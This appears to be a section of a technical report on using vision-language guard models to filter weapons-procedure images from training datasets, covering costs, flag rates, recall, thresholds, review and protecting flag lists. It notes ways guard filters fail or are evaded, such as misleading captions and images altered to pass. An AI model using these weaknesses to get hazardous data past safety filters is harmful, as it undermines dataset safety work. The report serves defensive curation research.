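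Skipping the reasoning and flagging every uncertain image would be cheaper, provided the curator can accept losing that many images.

### Filtering cost compared with training cost

O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive pipeline for filtering text used only 0.83% as much computation as one training run. About two thirds of that went to using a large language model to prepare examples for the classifier. Running the finished classifier over the data took about 0.25% of the training computation. The complete filtering run lasted a day and a half on 80 H100s, a newer and faster GPU than the A100, or about 2,900 GPU-hours.

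The filter needed little computation partly because the classifier was small and partly because the blocklist cleared more than 90% of the documents first. If the classifier had run on every document, it would have needed roughly 3% as much computation as training, assuming that the cleared documents were about as long as the others.

The same kind of estimate works for images. By a common rule of thumb that O'Brien and colleagues cite, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while only reading a token takes about two. Suppose a guard model reads each image once, and a new model then trains on each image once. The cost of filtering as a share of training is then:

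> share = guard model's parameters / (3 × new model's parameters)

| Guard model | New model with 7 billion parameters | New model with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 14% | 1.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 33% | 3.3% |

These shares leave out the policy prompt and any written answer. If the policy has as many tokens as the image and the software doesn't reuse the policy's computation across images, the shares double. But a developer has to filter the data only once, and can then train several models on it or one model several times.

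Running a 7-billion-parameter guard model therefore adds little to the cost of training a very large model, but it is a considerable expense for a group training a model of the guard's own size. That group has more reason to use a smaller guard model or find a first stage that needs little compute, like the blocklist.

The guard model's place among the other filters can affect compute time even more than its size. About one in 28 of MONET's 2.9 billion original images reached the final dataset. At PolicyShiftGuard-7B's speed, checking all the original images would take about 132,000 GPU-hours, while checking only those that passed the other filters would take about 4,700.

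## Running a guard model over a dataset and acting on its flags

When researchers ran LlavaGuard over large image datasets, it usually rated about 1% of the images unsafe. These results give a curator a rough idea of how many flags to expect, although none of the researchers were looking for weapons procedures or measured how many unsafe images LlavaGuard missed. If the target is as rare as a weapons procedure, most of the flags will probably be false alarms, and the curator has to decide how to handle them.

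### What LlavaGuard flagged

Helff and colleagues used LlavaGuard to audit ImageNet. The model put 105,000 of the 1.3 million images in one of its nine hazard categories and rated 20,000 of those unsafe, including 11,000 of the 36,000 in O6 (weapons, drugs and alcohol). An older classifier had flagged over 40,000 ImageNet images, but a manual check showed that it failed to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones.

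LlavaGuard's base model flagged 23,000 ImageNet images as unsafe, including only 22% of those LlavaGuard flagged. About 4,400 images were flagged by both models and about 34,000 by only one. Most of the base model's flags were for hate and harassment, a category that few ImageNet images seem likely to fit.

Two other projects used LlavaGuard on training data. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues cleaned the image-caption pairs used to pretrain LLaVA, an open vision-language model (*Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, 2025). Friedrich, Helff and colleagues checked a large set of AI-generated images and a sample of web photographs from MONET (*No Safe Dose*, 2026).

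| Dataset | Images | Rated unsafe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 20,000 | 1.5% |
| LLaVA pretraining data | 558,000 | 7,600 | 1.4% |
| AI-generated training images | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% |
| Web photographs from MONET | 1.5 million | 14,000 | 0.9% |

Helff and colleagues also audited CC12M (captioned web images), COCO (everyday photographs) and Stylebreeder (AI-generated art), and published charts of how many images fell into each category. Like the figures in the table, these are counts of flags and don't show how many were correct.

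### Four guard models on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues ran three other classifiers on the same images as LlavaGuard, including the safety checker that comes with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

| Guard model | AI-generated images flagged | Web photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 2.4% | 1.2% |
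| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 12.8% | 3.4% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged about ten times as many AI-generated images here as LlavaGuard did, which is surprising because it flagged almost none of the unsafe images in LlavaGuard's test set. Different prompts may explain this contrast, as well as Llama Guard 4's conflicting scores. A curator who relied on either result alone would have badly misjudged how many images the model would remove.

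The MONET photographs had already passed the dataset's own filters for sexual content, but 6.1% of them were still flagged by at least one of the four guard models. Many of these flags probably arose because the guard models also cover violence, weapons and other hazards. When a dataset's documentation describes it as filtered for safety, a curator should check which kinds of content the filter covered.

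### Why human agreement doesn't measure recall

In the agreement study described earlier, three reviewers accepted 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings. The reviewers were colleagues of the researchers, not safety specialists. The images were a random sample from a mix of real and AI-generated datasets.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of unsafe images LlavaGuard catches. To measure this share, called recall, a researcher needs images known to be unsafe, including ones the model missed. A random sample of a web dataset contains very few unsafe images.

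Suppose a dataset of a million images contains 100 stool-assembly sheets, and a guard model flags nothing. A random sample of 315 images has only about a 3% chance of including a sheet, so reviewers would probably agree with every verdict they saw, even though the model's recall is zero. Checking only flagged images wouldn't reveal the missed sheets either, because it measures precision.

A curator can estimate recall by planting known examples in the dataset before the run and counting how many the model flags. If it flags 170 of 200 planted assembly sheets, its recall on similar sheets is about 85%. The planted sheets should vary as much as real ones do, with phone photographs and handwritten pages as well as clean scans. For weapons, the planted images would have to come from the small restricted set of real procedures, and someone would have to remove them before training.

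Searching for similar images is another way to find harmful images that the filter missed. After filtering MONET, Aubin and colleagues took a small set of known sexual images, inspected the 100 images that an image-similarity model placed closest to them, and found no further harmful content. This check takes little work, but it can find only images that resemble the examples, so a search that starts from printed manuals could easily miss a handwritten page.

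### What removal did to a trained model

Friedrich and colleagues also tested whether removing flagged images makes a model safer. They trained the same image generator on versions of the AI-generated dataset with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe pictures. The model trained without the images LlavaGuard had flagged still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model trained with the original 1.2% of unsafe images left in. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

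The gain was small for weapons and drugs. This category, O6, supplied 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but removing all the unsafe images lowered its share of outputs only from 3.7% to 2.9%. Friedrich and colleagues think the generator can combine safe images into unsafe scenes. LlavaGuard's policy also allows many pictures of weapons, so the generator would still have learned from the filtered data what a gun looks like.

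This is weak evidence against filtering out procedures. A model can learn what a gun looks like from thousands of harmless photographs, but it probably can't learn a specific sequence of steps from them. The text experiments described earlier suggest that filtering works best on this kind of precise knowledge. Nobody appears to have tested filtering on images of procedures.

### What developers report filtering

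No public model report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a filter that removes images for CBRN content. The filters that developers describe mostly target sexual content and sometimes violence. *MindVL* (2025), for example, lists scores for pornography and violence among its filters for image-text pairs.

Some papers describe their filtering in terms broad enough to include weapons without naming them. *Xuanwu* (2026) mentions a safety model that intercepts sexual "and other violating content". *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) describes filtering data for an image generator by collecting a few dozen examples of illegal or meaningless images, then searching for similar ones and removing them. A curator could use the same method for weapons procedures, but would need real examples to start the search.

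Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training data for Beam, a large open-weight language model. It leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. Reflection tested the finished model's knowledge of sensitive biology with a written test of virology laboratory skills. Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

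Companies may filter images for weapons content without saying so. *Haste Makes Waste* (2026) observes that developers of image generators usually disclose little about their training data. A company might have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons filter private, but other developers can't learn from its mistakes if it doesn't publish its results.

### Whether to include the caption or page text

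LlavaGuard was trained to judge an image against a policy, so adding a caption to its prompt is untested. A caption could help when a page shows only a screw and a joint, because the words might identify the finished object. But if the caption calls a detailed diagram "educational", the model might wrongly apply an exception that the image alone would not have triggered.

It therefore seems safer to judge the image and the caption separately and flag the pair if either one fails. Kanjula and colleagues did this with LlavaGuard for the images and Toxic-BERT, a classifier for abusive language, for the captions. They removed 7,531 pairs, 420 of them because of the caption alone. A weapons filter would need a different text classifier, since weapons instructions rarely contain abusive language.

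The text of the surrounding web page can identify an object even when the caption doesn't. But many image datasets store only the caption and a link, so the curator would have to download the page, which may no longer exist. Downloading pages makes more sense for the few images whose subject the guard model can't identify than for the whole dataset.

Replacing web captions with machine-written ones could turn a weapons diagram into written instructions. For MONET, Aubin and colleagues had several VLMs write new captions, and some of these spelled out a plant drawing's labels, which the original caption had left out. A curator should run the image filter before this step and a text filter after it. The text filter may catch some diagrams that the image filter missed, although a captioning model may also leave out dangerous details.

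### Setting the threshold

If a guard model gives each image a score, the curator has to choose the score above which an image is flagged. *Haste Makes Waste* describes a typical choice, keeping images from a web dataset that scored below 0.2 for sexual content. It calls this threshold conservative because over 90% of the images passed. The pass rate shows how much data the filter removes, but not how many unsafe images get through.

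A better method is to lower the threshold until the model catches, say, 95% of the assembly sheets in the matched test images described earlier. The curator then runs the model on a random sample of the real dataset to see how much it would remove. Saving the score of every image lets the curator change the threshold later without running the model again.

Even a low false positive rate produces a huge number of false alarms in a large dataset. Suppose a billion images include 10,000 assembly sheets, and a guard model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%:

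- **Sheets flagged:** 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000
- **Sheets missed:** 10,000 − 9,000 = 1,000
- **Harmless images flagged:** 0.01 × 999,990,000, or about 10 million
- **Precision:** 9,000 / 10,009,000, or about 0.09%

For every sheet it finds, the model flags about 1,100 harmless images. Nobody knows how common weapons procedures are in web images, but they are probably rare. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which describes a large dataset for training guard models, reports that many harmful scenarios appear too rarely in web images to be covered systematically. The dataset includes millions of generated images to fill the gaps.

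As with OpenAI's filters, the losses won't be spread evenly. If false alarms make up 1% of the dataset and all of them are technical drawings, which make up 2%, the filter removes half the technical drawings. Before removing anything, the curator should look at a few hundred flagged images and count how many are chemistry diagrams, repair manuals and other material worth keeping.

### Combining several guard models

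A curator who runs more than one guard model also has to decide how many must flag an image before removing it. When filtering, curators usually remove an image if any model flags it, as Aubin and colleagues did when they removed 1.19 million images from MONET for sexual content.

*SafeVision* (2025) used the opposite rule. It ran a small classifier over a dataset of 400 million web images, asked four VLMs about the images the classifier picked out, and kept an image as an unsafe example only if all four agreed. This suited its purpose of collecting correctly labelled training examples for a guard model, because losing some was acceptable. A filter using this rule would let too much through. If each of four models recognises 90% of assembly sheets and their errors are independent, all four recognise only 66% of them (0.9 to the fourth power).

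Removing every image that any model flags can also let one oversensitive model determine most of the result. Friedrich and colleagues tested a version of their dataset that kept only images all four guard models rated safe. This removed 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, almost entirely because of Llama Guard 3 Vision. The trained model's rate of unsafe pictures fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. A curator should check what each model adds before removing images based on its flags alone.

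### Remove, review or label

Removing every flagged image is the simplest option and often the best. At 10 seconds per image, reviewing the 10 million flags in the example would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work for one person, and subject experts are too scarce for that.

A second model can make review practical. Suppose a stronger model checks the flagged images, confirms 95% of the real sheets and clears 98% of the false alarms. That leaves about 8,600 sheets and 200,000 harmless images, which one person could review in around 580 hours. In practice the second model would probably clear fewer false alarms, because different models often misclassify the same drawings. The curator could also limit this step to technical drawings and delete the other flagged images.

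A second model that checks the guard model's flags should receive the image itself. Kanjula and colleagues had Command R+, a language model, review LlavaGuard's written verdicts on the 7,600 images it had flagged. Command R+ confirmed 7,111 of them, but it worked only from LlavaGuard's descriptions, so it could not detect when LlavaGuard had described an image incorrectly. Reviewing flagged images also cannot recover images that the guard model failed to flag.

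When reviewers confirm a real procedure, the curator should look for copies of it and for other pages from the same source. Aubin and colleagues used a copy-detection model that recognises cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of a picture, and it found 5.2 million near-duplicates that simpler methods had missed. They also removed 2.4 million images by blocking the websites they came from, mainly to exclude stock photographs. Blocking a site that hosts weapons manuals could remove pages that look harmless on their own.

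Labelling leaves the images in the dataset and lets each developer decide how to use them. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an image generator on labelled data by splitting parts of the network into branches and dividing each caption between them. For a picture of a rifle on sand, one branch learns from "an assault rifle" and a shared branch from "a dark object resting on sand". After training, the developer deletes the branch that learned the unsafe objects.

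The method worked well in tests on ImageNet, where 131 dog classes counted as safe and the other 869 stood in for unsafe content. One version of the model almost never produced the "unsafe" objects and had an FID of 8.35 (a measure of image quality, where lower is better). A model trained only on the safe classes scored 10.72, and one trained on all the classes scored 7.92.

This approach has two weaknesses for weapons procedures. The shared branch keeps everything except the object's identity, which for an assembly sheet could include how the parts join. To prevent this, the developer would have to treat the steps as the unsafe part, which the experiments didn't test. The quality benefit would probably be small, because the safe-only model in these tests lost most of its training data, whereas Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of theirs and saw no measurable drop in quality.

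### Protecting the list of flagged images

Many web datasets consist of links and captions, so publishing a list of flagged images could lead readers straight to the hazardous pages that the curator wanted to keep out of a model. The danger increases as the list becomes more accurate. In the example, the raw flags include 9,000 sheets and 10 million harmless images, while a list that experts have reviewed contains almost only the sheets.

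If the original dataset is public, publishing only the cleaned version still exposes the removed items, because anyone can compare the two. Someone could do this with the LLaVA pretraining data, for example, since both versions are available. The risk there is small because the removed images are mostly offensive rather than instructive, but it would be greater if the removed items were weapons procedures.

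Friedrich and colleagues released their safety labels only to researchers who apply for access. Even access by application is probably too open for weapons procedures. A curator could publish total counts and error rates and keep the scores and links on a restricted system. The curator should delete the confirmed images once nobody needs them for testing, but could keep digital fingerprints to recognise exact or near copies in later datasets.

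People who want an image to stay in a dataset can also alter it deliberately so that a guard model rates it safe.
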